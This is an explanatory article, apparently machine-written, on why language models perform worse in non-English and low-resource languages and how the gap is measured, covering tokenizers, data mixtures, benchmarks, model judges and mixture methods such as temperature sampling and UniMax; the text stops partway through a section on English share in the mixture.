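# Training language models to answer equally well across languages

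## How training makes a model better in some languages than in others

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. Companies build chat assistants such as ChatGPT on these models. Most models work best in English and a handful of other widely written languages, and make more mistakes in the rest. The cross-language gap is the difference between a model's score in English and its score in another language on the same task. It tends to be widest for low-resource languages, which have little digital text usable for training, and narrower for high-resource languages such as Spanish or German.

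A developer makes a chat assistant in four steps, and English can gain an advantage at each one. The developer first builds a tokenizer, a small program that cuts text into pieces. The model then learns to predict text during pretraining. Instruction fine-tuning then trains it to respond to requests, and preference training steers it towards the answers that people or other models judge to be better.

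### The tokenizer

A model processes text as tokens, each of which may be a whole common word, a fragment of a rarer one, or a single character or byte. The developer fixes the vocabulary, the list of possible tokens, before pretraining starts. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens and GPT-4o's about 200,000. Developers usually build the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, in which a program starts with single bytes, joins the pair that most often appears side by side in a sample of text into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. If most of the sample is English, most of the tokens will be English letter sequences. A common English word then becomes a single token, while a common Amharic word may be split into characters or even bytes.

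In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) measured the effect on 2,009 English sentences and their professional translations into the languages of India. The table gives each language's token count as a multiple of the same tokenizer's count for the English sentences. GPT-5 uses the same tokenizer as GPT-4o. Sarvam is an Indian company that builds models for Indian languages.

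| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-105B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Mizo | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.78 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 1.47 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

Odia needs almost three times as many tokens as Bengali on GPT-4o's tokenizer, even though the two languages are closely related. Sarvam's tokenizer nearly removes that difference, so most of the extra tokens come from the choice of vocabulary rather than the language. The alphabet is only part of the explanation, since Mizo uses Latin letters and still needs close to twice as many tokens as English on all three tokenizers.

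Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, and models write their answers one token at a time, so the same exchange costs more and takes longer in a language that splits into more tokens. In a hypothetical example by Arimbur and colleagues, a customer-support service that handles 100,000 chats a month on GPT-4o would pay about 57,000 rupees in English and 284,000 in Odia. Prices also differ between providers, and according to *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, the choice of tokenizer alone can change the cost of processing a given amount of Khmer about sixfold.

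Extra tokens also use up the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take into account at once. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) calculated that a window of 128,000 tokens on GPT-5's tokenizer holds about 105,000 words of English, 68,000 of Swahili and 14,000 of Amharic, based on 1.22 tokens per word for English, 1.87 for Swahili and 8.97 for Amharic. The word counts probably overstate the disadvantage of some languages, because a language that says in one word what English says in three or four needs fewer words to say the same thing. Counting tokens for whole translated sentences, as Arimbur and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

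It is less clear whether splitting words into many tokens makes the answers themselves worse. Somide cites work by Rust and colleagues that links the number of tokens per word to the quality of a model's results. Arimbur and colleagues cite Schmidt and colleagues, who showed that fewer tokens do not by themselves make a better model. Languages whose words are split into many tokens usually also have little text, so the two causes are hard to separate.

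### Pretraining

Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage. The model predicts each token in its training text from the ones before it, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the correct token a little more likely. Researchers track progress with the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text that they have held back from training. For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct one. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in ten gives 2.30. A lower average loss over a large sample means a better model of the language. Researchers who compare losses across languages usually correct for differences in how much text each token carries, because a token of Odia often carries less than a token of English.

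A model learns most about the languages it sees most, and English is the most common language on the web. It was the language of 49.5 percent of websites in August 2026, against 6.0 percent for Spanish and 5.9 percent for German, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). The share depends on the method. OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, estimates shares by page instead of by site in *www state of multilingualism*, and puts English at about 20 percent, Chinese at 19 and Hindi below 4. Most of the world's languages have a tiny share by either measure. Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) note in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* that people speak more than 7,000 languages and that easily available data covers only around 1,500 of them.

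The amount of training text in each language depends on what the developer takes from the web as well as on what the web supplies. Developers choose the data mixture, which is each language's share of the training text, and they have often tilted it further towards English. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) points out that only 8 percent of the training tokens for Meta's Llama 3, a widely used model from 2024, were non-English. The remaining 92 percent is far above even the highest estimate of English's share of the web.

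Developers also measure the mixture in tokens, so the tokenizer's unevenness affects it too. If two languages receive a billion tokens each and one of them needs twice as many tokens per sentence, the model trains on half as many sentences in that language for the same money. Training it on the same content would take twice as many tokens. *The Token Tax* (2025) estimates that this would cost four times as much, assuming that computation grows with the square of the text's length, but that assumption fits only one part of the model's computation. Longpre and colleagues use the more common rule that training cost rises in proportion to the number of tokens, which means the cost would double.

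Peppin and colleagues report that existing datasets for low-resource languages are also often too poor in quality for training. Developers normally improve a dataset by removing duplicates and weak documents, but the filters may not work equally well in all languages, and a developer who starts with little text has less to spare.

### Fine-tuning and preference training

After pretraining, a model does little except continue text. If a user types a question, the model may well respond with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Instruction fine-tuning teaches it to answer instead, using example requests and good answers that make up a much smaller dataset than the pretraining text. According to Peppin and colleagues, the datasets for this stage are almost entirely in English. The model then has to apply what it learned from English requests to a request in Yoruba,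 which is hard if it saw little Yoruba in pretraining.

In preference training, a judge compares two or more answers to the same request, and the training algorithm makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. The judge can be a person or another language model. Human judges who are fluent in a low-resource language are harder to find and organise. Model judges have the same weaknesses as other models, and Peppin and colleagues expect them to be less reliable in low-resource languages. They are writing about judges used in evaluation, but an unreliable judge would do more damage in training, because the model would learn the judge's errors.

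Peppin and colleagues also describe how the gap can reinforce itself. Developers increasingly train new models on text that older models have written. Good text of this kind is available for languages that already have a capable model, so these languages receive more good training material and the others fall further behind.

### How languages help and hinder each other

A model uses many of the same parameters for all its languages, so training on one language can improve or worsen its performance in others.

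Transfer is improvement in one language that comes from training on another. For example, Norwegian shares much of its vocabulary and grammar with Swedish, so a model trained on Swedish learns a good deal that helps it predict Norwegian. *ATLAS* (Longpre and Ebrahimi, 2026), a summary of the larger study on Google's research site, lists Swedish and German as the languages that help Norwegian most, and Indonesian as the language that helps Malay.

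Training on one language can also make a model worse in another, which is called interference. Longpre and colleagues found this for Urdu and Pashto, which did badly when combined with every other language in the comparison.

To measure transfer and interference between languages, Longpre and colleagues trained one model on a single language, say Norwegian, for 42 billion tokens and recorded its loss. They trained a second model on an equal mixture of Norwegian and Swedish and counted how many tokens it needed to reach the same loss in Norwegian. If Swedish had no effect, the second model would need 84 billion tokens, since only half of its training data is Norwegian.Requiring fewer tokens than that indicates transfer, while requiring more indicates interference. They converted the result into a score on which zero means no effect, and a model that needed only 63 billion tokens would score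 +0.5. They measured 80 language pairs directly and estimated the rest of a table of 1,444 from other training signals.

English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison. Pairs that share a script had a higher average score (−0.23) than pairs that do not (−0.39). Both averages are below zero, so a language picked at random is more likely to slow the learning of another than to speed it up. Help from a second language is still valuable when the developer has run out of text in the first.

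A plausible cause of interference is the model's limited size. A fixed number of parameters has to hold the vocabulary, grammar and facts of every language in the mixture, and each new language takes up some of the room. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) called this problem the curse of multilinguality, a term researchers still use: adding languages to a model of fixed size can, beyond some point, worsen its performance in each of them.

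Conneau and colleagues at Facebook trained models of the same size on 7, 15, 30, 60 and 100 languages and tested them on XNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Going from 7 languages to 15 raised accuracy, most of all in the low-resource languages, Swahili and Urdu. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in high- and low-resource languages alike. Overall accuracy was 71.8 percent with 7 languages and 67.7 percent with 100. When they enlarged the models as they added languages, the larger 30-language model matched the 7-language one. The 100-language model still did worse, partly because all its languages had to share a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens.

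So the curse was always a claim about models of a given size. The models in those experiments were tiny by today's standards, and they filled in missing words instead of writing answers. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) found no significant curse in models of up to 3 billion parameters trained on as many as 400 languages, and attributed the earlier losses to limited capacity and noisy text in the smaller languages. The usual view now, as in *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026), is that the curse affects small models most and may do little damage to large ones.

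### Who is affected

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users write to it mainly in a language other than English. The figure covers adults on free and paid individual plans, not company accounts. The largest groups write in Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, for which a good deal of text exists, so the figure doesn't imply that half of all users are badly served. But among languages with at least a million users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have grown fastest in share since July 2023.

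Figures on users also miss people who have found the tools useless to them or who cannot get online. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of the World Bank's Atlas of Global Development, report that in May 2025 internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income countries. They name several causes, including language, the price of mobile data and a lack of digital skills. Models are less accurate in languages spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries because these languages have far too little text, while the languages of wealthy countries have substantial datasets. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, from August 2026, reports that the web underrepresents even some languages with hundreds of millions of speakers.

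Developers can intervene at any of the four steps, but most interventions can make the model worse in other languages. Text in Hausa may replace text in English, and a new language may take up model capacity that was used for French. The cross-language gap is a difference between two scores, so it narrows when English gets worse as well as when Hausa gets better. Evaluating a method for closing the gap therefore requires checking both whether the model improves in its weaker languages and whether it gets worse in English or any other well-served language.

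## Measuring the gap and deciding what counts as success

Researchers usually summarize a model's scores in English and other languages with one of four figures. The point gap is the difference in points between the English score and another language's score. The parity ratio is the other language's score divided by the English score. The average score is the mean over all tested languages, and the worst-language score is the lowest of them.

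The best model can depend on which of the four figures is used. Suppose a model scores 90 in English and 60 in Swahili, and the developer tries two new training recipes, B and C.

| | English | Swahili | Point gap | Parity ratio | Average | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 60 | 30 | 0.67 | 75 | 60 |
| Recipe B | 86 | 70 | 16 | 0.81 | 78 | 70 |
| Recipe C | 91 | 66 | 25 | 0.73 | 78.5 | 66 |

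Recipe B narrows the gap much more than Recipe C but lowers the English score by 4 points. Recipe C improves Swahili less and leaves the English score unchanged. C has a slightly better average, while B does better on the other three figures.

Like the point gap, the parity ratio improves when English gets worse. A model that scored 70 in English and 60 in Swahili would have a gap of 10 and a ratio of 0.86, better than either recipe, although Swahili speakers would have gained nothing. The worst-language score avoids this problem but ignores every language except the lowest. The average can hide a large drop in one language. For example, in a test of 20 languages, one-point gains in 19 languages cancel out a 19-point loss in the other.

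The parity ratio can also make a difference look small when scores are high. If a model scores 95 in English and 90 in Hindi, its ratio is about 0.95, yet it makes twice as many mistakes in Hindi. On multiple-choice tests with four options, guessing scores about 25 percent, so even a model that understands nothing of a language gets a ratio well above zero.

Whether gaining 10 points in Swahili is worth losing 4 in English is a judgment that depends on who uses the model and whether a score of 60 is good enough for their purposes. A developer can at least report each language's score separately and decide before training how large a loss in English is acceptable. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score of 90 has a margin of error of about two points either way, so recipe C's extra point in English could easily be luck.

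### Substitution and addition

The measured harm to English also depends on how researchers set up the experiment. Suppose a developer has trained a model on 100 billion tokens of English and wants to know how 20 billion tokens of Swahili would affect its English. In a substitution study, the Swahili replaces some of the English, so the new model trains on 80 billion tokens of English and 20 billion of Swahili. In an addition study, the English stays at 100 billion tokens and the total rises to 120 billion.

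If the model gets worse at English in the substitution study, the cause could be that it saw less English text, that the Swahili interfered with what it learned, or both. The addition study doesn't reduce the amount of English text, so the same Swahili text can look harmful in the first study and harmless in the second. Training a third model on 80 billion tokens of English alone would separate the two causes. If it did as well in English as the mixed model, the whole loss would come from the missing English text.

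The experiment on Norwegian and Swedish by Longpre and colleagues allows both comparisons. Comparing the two models after 42 billion tokens each tests substitution, because the mixed model has seen half as much Norwegian. Training only the mixed model further, to 84 billion tokens, before comparing them tests addition.

Substitution is the right design for a developer with a fixed training budget, who has to take tokens from one language to give them to another. Addition suits a developer who has run out of good English text or can afford a longer training run. Its results can look better than they are, because the longer run costs 20 percent more in this example. If the developer had spent the same money on more English training, the resulting model might have done better in English than the multilingual one.

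### Where the leading models stand

The best models now score nearly as well on translated exams as on the English versions. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a documentation page for Claude users, gives each model's score on Global-MMLU as a percentage of its English score. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of school, university and professional subjects, and Global-MMLU extends it to 42 languages. The first four columns of the table come from the November 2026 version of the page. The last two come from an earlier version, which used a different translation of MMLU, by professional translators, so the two sets are only roughly comparable. Haiku is the cheapest model in each generation.

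| Language | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 4.1 (earlier test) | Haiku 4.5 (earlier test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 99.8 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 96.4 |
| Hindi | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.5 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 92.4 |
| Bengali | 99.2 | 98.6 | 97.2 | 95.4 | 95.7 | 90.4 |
| Swahili | 99.2 | 98.3 | 96.9 | 94.0 | 89.8 | 78.3 |
| Yoruba | 98.5 | 96.3 | 93.6 | 87.0 | 80.3 | 52.7 |

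Opus 4.1 had the highest Yoruba figure in the earlier version, at about 80 percent. Even allowing for the change of test, the rise to 98.5 percent is large. The choice of model now matters more for Yoruba than for widely written languages. Moving from Fable 5.2 to Haiku 5.5 lowers the ratio by more than 11 points in Yoruba and by less than 2 in Spanish.

The smallest differences in the table mean little, because Anthropic left out questions that the models did not answer or its safety filters blocked. These made up as much as 1.7 percent of the questions for a single score, and Fable 5.2's whole shortfall in Yoruba is 1.5 percent. The models also ran at their highest effort setting, which uses the most computation on each answer. The table covers only 14 languages besides English, and many languages have far less text than Yoruba, which has tens of millions of speakers.

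Comparing Claude with its competitors requires giving them all the same test. *DEEPSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in 12 Southeast Asian languages, using professional translators to extend existing tests to languages that lacked them. The table gives the score in English, then the average over eight low-resource languages, including Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Ilocano.

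| Model | Mathematics | Science | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2 / 96.4 | 86.5 / 86.1 | 87.9 / 81.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.4 / 92.8 | 85.3 / 83.3 | 73.8 / 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8 / 95.4 | 84.9 / 82.6 | 87.1 / 80.3 |

All three are near parity in school mathematics and science, with ratios between 0.96 and 0.995. Small models are much further from parity. Qwen2.5-7B, an older open model, scored 93.2 in mathematics in English but 36.2 in the low-resource languages.

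The leading models lost more in question answering, where the ratios run from 0.89 to 0.93. In this task the model reads a passage and must copy the answer from it word for word. Models lost some of these points because of the strict format. GPT-5.6 Luna often paraphrased the answer, which explains why it scored low even in English. In languages with their own numerals, models often wrote Western digits where the passage used local ones. Either mistake would hardly matter to a user who wanted the information, but it would break a program that searches the passage for the exact answer.

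### Tests that still find large gaps

Reading a whole article is harder than reading an exam question. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) isolates article reading by giving five models the same 150 articles in up to 18 languages. The questions, expected answers and models' replies were always in English, so only the language of the article changed. The articles came from the online library of the Jehovah's Witnesses, whose human translators work in many languages that other test collections leave out.

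Each reply received a score from 0 to 1 based on how many words it shared with the expected answer. On questions that call for inference or an understanding of the whole article, the models averaged 0.456 when the article was in English and 0.378 across 16 other languages. The gap of 0.078 is about 17 percent of the English score. GPT-5.6 Terra had the smallest gap, at 0.062, and Gemini 3.6 Flash had a gap of 0.063.

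Claude Sonnet 5 had the best English score, 0.489, and the largest gap, 0.101. Subtracting the gap from the English score gives 0.388 for the other languages, which is still above the average for the five models. A buyer who chose the model with the smallest gap could therefore end up with one that scores lower in those languages.

The method probably exaggerates the gap with English, because another model wrote the questions and expected answers from the English articles. A model that reads the English version can reuse its wording and match the expected answer, while a model that reads the Portuguese version has to choose its own English wording and may lose points for a correct answer. This may explain why even Portuguese, a high-resource language, trailed English by 0.061, which was most of the total difference.

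Two other results still suggest that part of the gap is real. When people compared pairs of replies by the same model, without knowing which language the article had been in, they preferred the reply based on the higher-resource language in 61.6 percent of 138 clear decisions. Scores were also much lower for some languages than for Portuguese, which has the same disadvantage in wording. Ayacucho Quechua and Aymara, from the Andes, scored 0.059 and 0.048 below Portuguese, and Fon, from West Africa, scored 0.043 below it. Swahili scored slightly higher than Portuguese.

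Da Silva and Eicher also gave four of the models 36 of the questions without any article. The models averaged 0.285 from general knowledge and guesswork. The English article raised this by 0.147, the Portuguese one by 0.087 and the Fon one by only 0.006. The sample is small, but it suggests that these models got almost no information from a text in Fon.

Gaps also remain when models carry out tasks instead of answering questions. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as an email program or a calendar, and take several steps on its own. *OMNILINGUALGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) translates a set of agent tasks from English into ten languages, including Spanish, German, Hindi and Japanese. Each task takes place on a simulated phone with an invented person's messages and appointments. An agent passes a task if it succeeds in at least one of three attempts.

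| Agent | English | Average of ten languages | Point gap | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7 | 73.6 | 9.1 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4 | 58.5 | 9.9 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2 | 53.4 | 8.8 | 0.86 |

Gemini had the smallest point gap of the seven agents in the study, but Claude had a better parity ratio and solved far more tasks in the other languages. These models are older than the newest in Anthropic's table, so the two sets of results cover different systems. Still, gaps of 9 points in mostly high-resource languages are much larger than any on the translated exams in those languages.

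Allowing Claude three attempts makes the gap look smaller. The gap was 14.0 points on a single attempt and 17.5 when all three attempts had to succeed. Claude could still solve most of the tasks outside English, but less reliably. A user who asks an agent to send an email or book a meeting usually needs the first attempt to work.

Caciolai and colleagues examined a sample of Claude's failures and attributed about 55 percent of this gap to the model, 35 percent to faulty translation and 10 percent to mistakes by the automatic grader. Human reviewers agreed with 91 percent of the classifications they checked. The researchers did not repeat the analysis for the other agents. In one mistranslated task, the English version asks about events "whose titles begin with" a certain word, but the Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions used words for a job title. Claude passed all three attempts in English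 and failed all three in each of the other languages.

They also tested four Qwen 3.5 models of different sizes and concluded that the gap does not close as models grow. That conclusion depends on the metric. From the weakest model to the strongest, the English score rose from about 18 to 32, and the average of the other languages rose from about 10 to 19. The point gap widened from 8 to 13, but the parity ratio improved from about 0.55 to 0.60.

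### What translated multiple-choice tests miss

In a multiple-choice test, the model has to understand the question but answers with only a letter, so it doesn't need to write in the question's language. It may not even reason in that language. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) found that most of the reasoning models wrote before answering was in English, whatever the language of the question.

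They argue that popular multilingual tests mainly measure mathematical reasoning and factual recall. Their evidence comes from six open models (three systems, each in two versions). The models' ranking on a translated mathematics competition closely followed their ranking on an English one, with a correlation of 0.94, where 1 means identical order. But the ranking on the translated competition had almost no relation (−0.09) to the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Six models are very few for such a claim. The argument is also a stronger objection to comparing models with each other than to the parity ratio, which compares a model with itself on the same questions. However, a parity ratio based on multiple-choice letters still doesn't measure how well a model writes.

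To test writing, Skorobogat and colleagues had models translate a passage from English through a chain of four languages and back into English. A second model then compared the result with the original and deducted points for each change in meaning. Gemini 3 Flash passed 97.0 percent of the time on chains of high-resource languages, but 59.2 percent on two chains with low-resource languages, where the next-best model passed 32.0 percent. Gemini did better on the African chain (78.5 percent), which runs through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, than on the South American one (40.0 percent), which includes Quechua and Guarani.

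These figures overstate how often a single translation fails, because an error at any of the five steps can spoil the result. If the steps were equally difficult and independent, a pass rate of 59 percent would mean each one succeeded about 90 percent of the time. Round-trip pass rates correlated closely with LMArena ratings (0.94), but this comparison again covered only six models, and only seven high-resource languages. It remains unclear whether the method predicts what speakers of Quechua or Hausa think of a model's writing. The method also misses some faults of style, because a clumsy or impolite translation can still be translated back into good English.

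A test that is too easy can also hide a gap. In *XLGoBench*, Jain, Jyothi and colleagues (2026) tested four models in English and six other languages on puzzles that a program can make as long as it likes, such as working out a ranking from a list of match results. Native speakers checked the few sentence patterns the program uses to build the puzzles. In every language, the models were almost always right on short puzzles and failed on very long ones. In between, accuracy usually fell at shorter lengths in the other languages than in English. On the ranking puzzle, at the length where the gap was widest, Gemini 3 Flash scored 19 to 35 points lower than in English, depending on the language.

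Those are worst-case figures, and some puzzles showed no clear gap. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did better in Chinese than in English on one puzzle. But the pattern is a reason to be cautious about ratios of 99 percent. If the strongest models can easily answer most of an exam's questions, near-parity on that exam doesn't guarantee near-parity on harder work.

Translation errors can have the opposite effect and create a gap where none exists. Jain and colleagues point to earlier studies that found mistakes in both MMLU and MGSM, the school mathematics test that Han and colleagues used. On MGSM, Gemini 2.5 Flash still had a gap of 1.2 percent between English and Telugu, and it is unclear whether the model or faults in the test caused it. As models approach parity, these errors make up a larger share of the remaining gap.

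Even an accurate translation may contain translationese, the unnatural wording typical of translated text. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their test may favour models trained on a lot of translated text, because their training data contains more of this wording. A model could then score well and still struggle with slang, spelling mistakes or messages that mix two languages.

Translated tests also carry over the subjects of the original. MMLU, for example, includes American history, and a model that can answer those questions in Yoruba may still do badly on questions about Nigerian history or law. Tests such as INCLUDE use questions from local sources instead, but as Skorobogat and colleagues note, the questions then differ between languages. If the German questions are about driving licences and the French ones about something else, a difference in score may reflect the topics more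 than the languages. A developer needs translated tests to measure the gap and local tests to find out whether the model is useful, and should not combine their scores into one figure.

### When a model does the grading

Requests for essays, summaries or advice have no single correct answer, so researchers often ask another model to grade the responses. Caciolai and colleagues summarise several studies in which model judges agreed with people less in lower-resource languages. In one, some verdicts were close to random when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. In another, judges preferred machine-translated text to human-written text, which would reward a model for writing translationese.

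The judge's instructions can also cause errors. The original grader for the agent tasks was given only English examples and could reject a correct message because it was in another language. Caciolai and colleagues rewrote the instructions and compared the new grader's verdicts with human verdicts. On the cases that needed the model judge, agreement was 0.97 in English and at least 0.89 in all ten other languages, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The check used translated English records, so it is weaker evidence about text that native speakers or models write directly in those languages.

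A strong judge can be consistent across many languages, but so can a judge that is equally bad in all of them, and its grades are useless. *Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on choosing the better of two answers about an image, in 25 languages. GPT-5 chose correctly 81.7 percent of the time in English and 80.6 percent in Kazakh, the only language in the set that the paper classes as low-resource. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 54.6 and 51.9 percent, little better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored about 40 percent in English and most other languages, partly because the researchers counted unreadable verdicts as wrong.

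The risk is therefore greatest with cheap judges and with languages that nobody has checked. A developer can have fluent speakers grade a sample in each language, compare their verdicts with the judge's, and repeat the comparison with the answers in reverse order. The developer can also let the judge read only English, as in the round-trip test. This avoids the judge's weakness in the other language, but the judge then never reads the text a user would see.

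### Differences that accuracy does not capture

Two answers can be equally accurate and still leave users with different impressions. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) examined the values that Claude expresses in conversation, such as encouragement, caution or precision. The researchers sampled 309,815 conversations with three Claude models in 20 languages, in which users made subjective requests, such as asking whether to take a new job. Claude labelled which of 339 values appeared in each conversation. The researchers then reduced the labels to four scales, one of which runs from warmth to rigour, and adjusted for the topic, the task and the values the user had expressed.

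Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it more often praised the user's ideas and joked. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. It deferred to the user most in Arabic and was most cautious in English. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is.

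A multiple-choice exam would not reveal differences in how Claude behaves across languages, and it isn't obvious that a developer should remove them. Languages have different conventions of politeness, so a reply that sounds direct in Russian may sound rude in Hindi. The differences could also arise because Claude learned its intended behaviour less well in languages with less training data. The researchers say they don't yet know which explanation applies, or how much of the variation users want.

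The four scales together account for only 15 percent of the variation in the values Claude expressed, and because Claude did the labelling, some of the differences could come from how it reads each language. A more direct test would be to give the model the same flawed business plan in both languages and ask fluent speakers what the replies convey. If the Hindi reply is friendlier but still points out the flaw, the replies differ only in manner, but if it leaves the flaw out, Hindi speakers are getting worse advice.

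## Dividing the pretraining text among languages

Before pretraining, a developer has to choose the data mixture. The simplest choice is to keep natural shares, so that a language with 5 percent of the available text makes up 5 percent of the training data. This leaves almost nothing for low-resource languages. In *UniMax*, Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023) point out that mC4, a widely used collection of web text, contains over 92,000 times as much English as Yoruba. Equal shares would instead require repeating the text of low-resource languages many times. If a developer divided a trillion training tokens equally among mC4's 107 languages, the model would have to read the same Yoruba text more than 300 times.

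### Temperature sampling

Many developers settle on something in between by using temperature sampling. If n is the amount of unique text in a language, then:

share of the language = n^(1/τ) ÷ (sum of n^(1/τ) over all languages)

The developer chooses the temperature τ. At τ = 1, the formula gives the natural shares. Raising τ brings the languages' shares closer together, and at very high values they are nearly equal.

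Suppose three languages have 900 billion, 90 billion and 1 billion tokens of unique text, and the training budget is 100 billion tokens. With τ = 3.3, the formula turns the three amounts of text into 7.86, 3.91 and 1, which add up to 12.77. Dividing each number by that sum gives shares of 61.5, 30.6 and 7.8 percent. The table compares several methods, including UniMax, which the next part explains. Its figures can be read as either percentages or billions of tokens, because the budget is 100 billion.

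| Method | Large language | Medium language | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shares | 90.8 | 9.1 | 0.1 |
| τ = 1.43 | 82.8 | 16.5 | 0.7 |
| τ = 3.3 | 61.5 | 30.6 | 7.8 |
| UniMax, at most four epochs | 48 | 48 | 4 |

The small language has only 1 billion tokens, so at τ = 3.3 the model trains on that text almost eight times. Repeated text is less useful than new text. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) cites work by Muennighoff and colleagues in which the benefit of repetition fell quickly after about four epochs.

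Chung and colleagues list five earlier multilingual models, whose developers chose temperatures between 1.43 and 3.33. Some papers report the exponent 1/τ instead, so a "temperature" of 0.3 may mean τ = 3.33. A developer can also choose τ to give a language a target share of the text. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), a study of tokenizers for Southeast Asian languages, used τ = 1.21 because it lowered English's share from 94.3 to 89.7 percent, the same as in Meta's Llama 2.

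The drawback of temperature sampling is that one number, τ, controls both the balance among the larger languages and how often the text of the smallest is repeated. In the example, a developer has to lower τ to 2.4 to limit the small language to about four epochs. The shares are then about 69, 27 and 4 percent, so most of the tokens taken from the small language go to the largest one.

### UniMax

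UniMax separates the two decisions. The developer sets a total budget and a maximum number of epochs, and the procedure makes the shares as equal as that limit allows:

1. Sort the languages from the least text to the most.
2. Divide the remaining budget equally among the languages that don't have an allocation yet.
3. If the smallest of these languages can use its equal part without exceeding the maximum number of epochs, give it that part. If not, give it only as much as the maximum allows.
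4. Subtract the allocation from the budget and repeat from step 2 with the next language.

In the example, an equal share is 33.3 billion tokens. The small language can supply only 4 billion within four epochs, so it gets that amount. The other two languages have enough text to split the remaining 96 billion equally, at 48 billion each.

The shares change with the length of training. With a budget of a trillion tokens, the small language still gets 4 billion, now only 0.4 percent of the total. The medium language reaches its limit of 360 billion, and the large one gets the remaining 636 billion. Temperature sampling at τ = 3.3 would keep the small language at 7.8 percent, so the model would go through its text 78 times.

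Chung and colleagues compared UniMax with natural shares and with τ = 3.33 in models of three sizes, the largest with 13 billion parameters. At τ = 3.33, the largest model conspicuously overfitted in Yoruba, meaning that it memorised the repeated text and got worse at predicting new text. The middle model overfitted a little. The smallest showed no obvious overfitting, but it did overfit when the researchers trained it for four times as long. A developer who tests a temperature in a short run with a small model could therefore miss the problem.

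They then fine-tuned the models on TyDi QA, a set of questions that native speakers wrote in nine languages. UniMax had the best average at every size, but the margins were small. In the longer run with the smallest model, it scored 83.1, against 82.8 for τ = 3.33 and 81.2 for natural shares. The limit on repetition mattered little at this size. In shorter runs, limits of one, five and ten epochs gave scores of 82.2, 81.5 and 81.8. Larger models memorise more easily, so they may be more sensitive to the limit.

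*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), which describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialising in Russian, reports worse results with UniMax. The developers trained test models on nearly 50 billion tokens of Wikipedia and measured their perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss), where lower is better. The table shows four of the seven languages reported.

| Method | English | Russian | Bulgarian | Low-resource language |
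|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shares | 7.37 | 5.68 | 6.59 | 3.86 |
| τ = 1.43 | 7.47 | 5.86 | 6.30 | 3.55 |
| τ = 3.33 | 8.42 | 6.01 | 5.92 | 3.22 |
| UniMax, at most six epochs | 8.68 | 6.14 | 6.68 | 3.87 |

UniMax lowered performance in English and Russian without improving it in the low-resource language. One possible reason is that Wikipedia is so small that a run of this length repeats it even under natural shares. A limit of six epochs may therefore have left the smaller languages with little more text than they already had.

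The mild temperature, τ = 1.43, looks like a better tradeoff than Gamayun's developers concluded. It raised English perplexity by 1.4 percent and lowered the low-resource language's by 8 percent. Raising τ to 3.33 doubled the improvement in the low-resource language, but it increased English perplexity by 14 percent, about ten times as much as τ = 1.43 did. The developers kept natural shares because they cared most about English and Russian, but a developer with other priorities could reasonably choose τ = 1.43 based on the same figures.

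### How much English the mixture can hold

Foroutan and colleagues trained models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages from mC4, varying the English share to test its effect. They divided the rest of the text among the other 29 languages with τ = 3.3 and ran the experiment as both a substitution study and an addition study.

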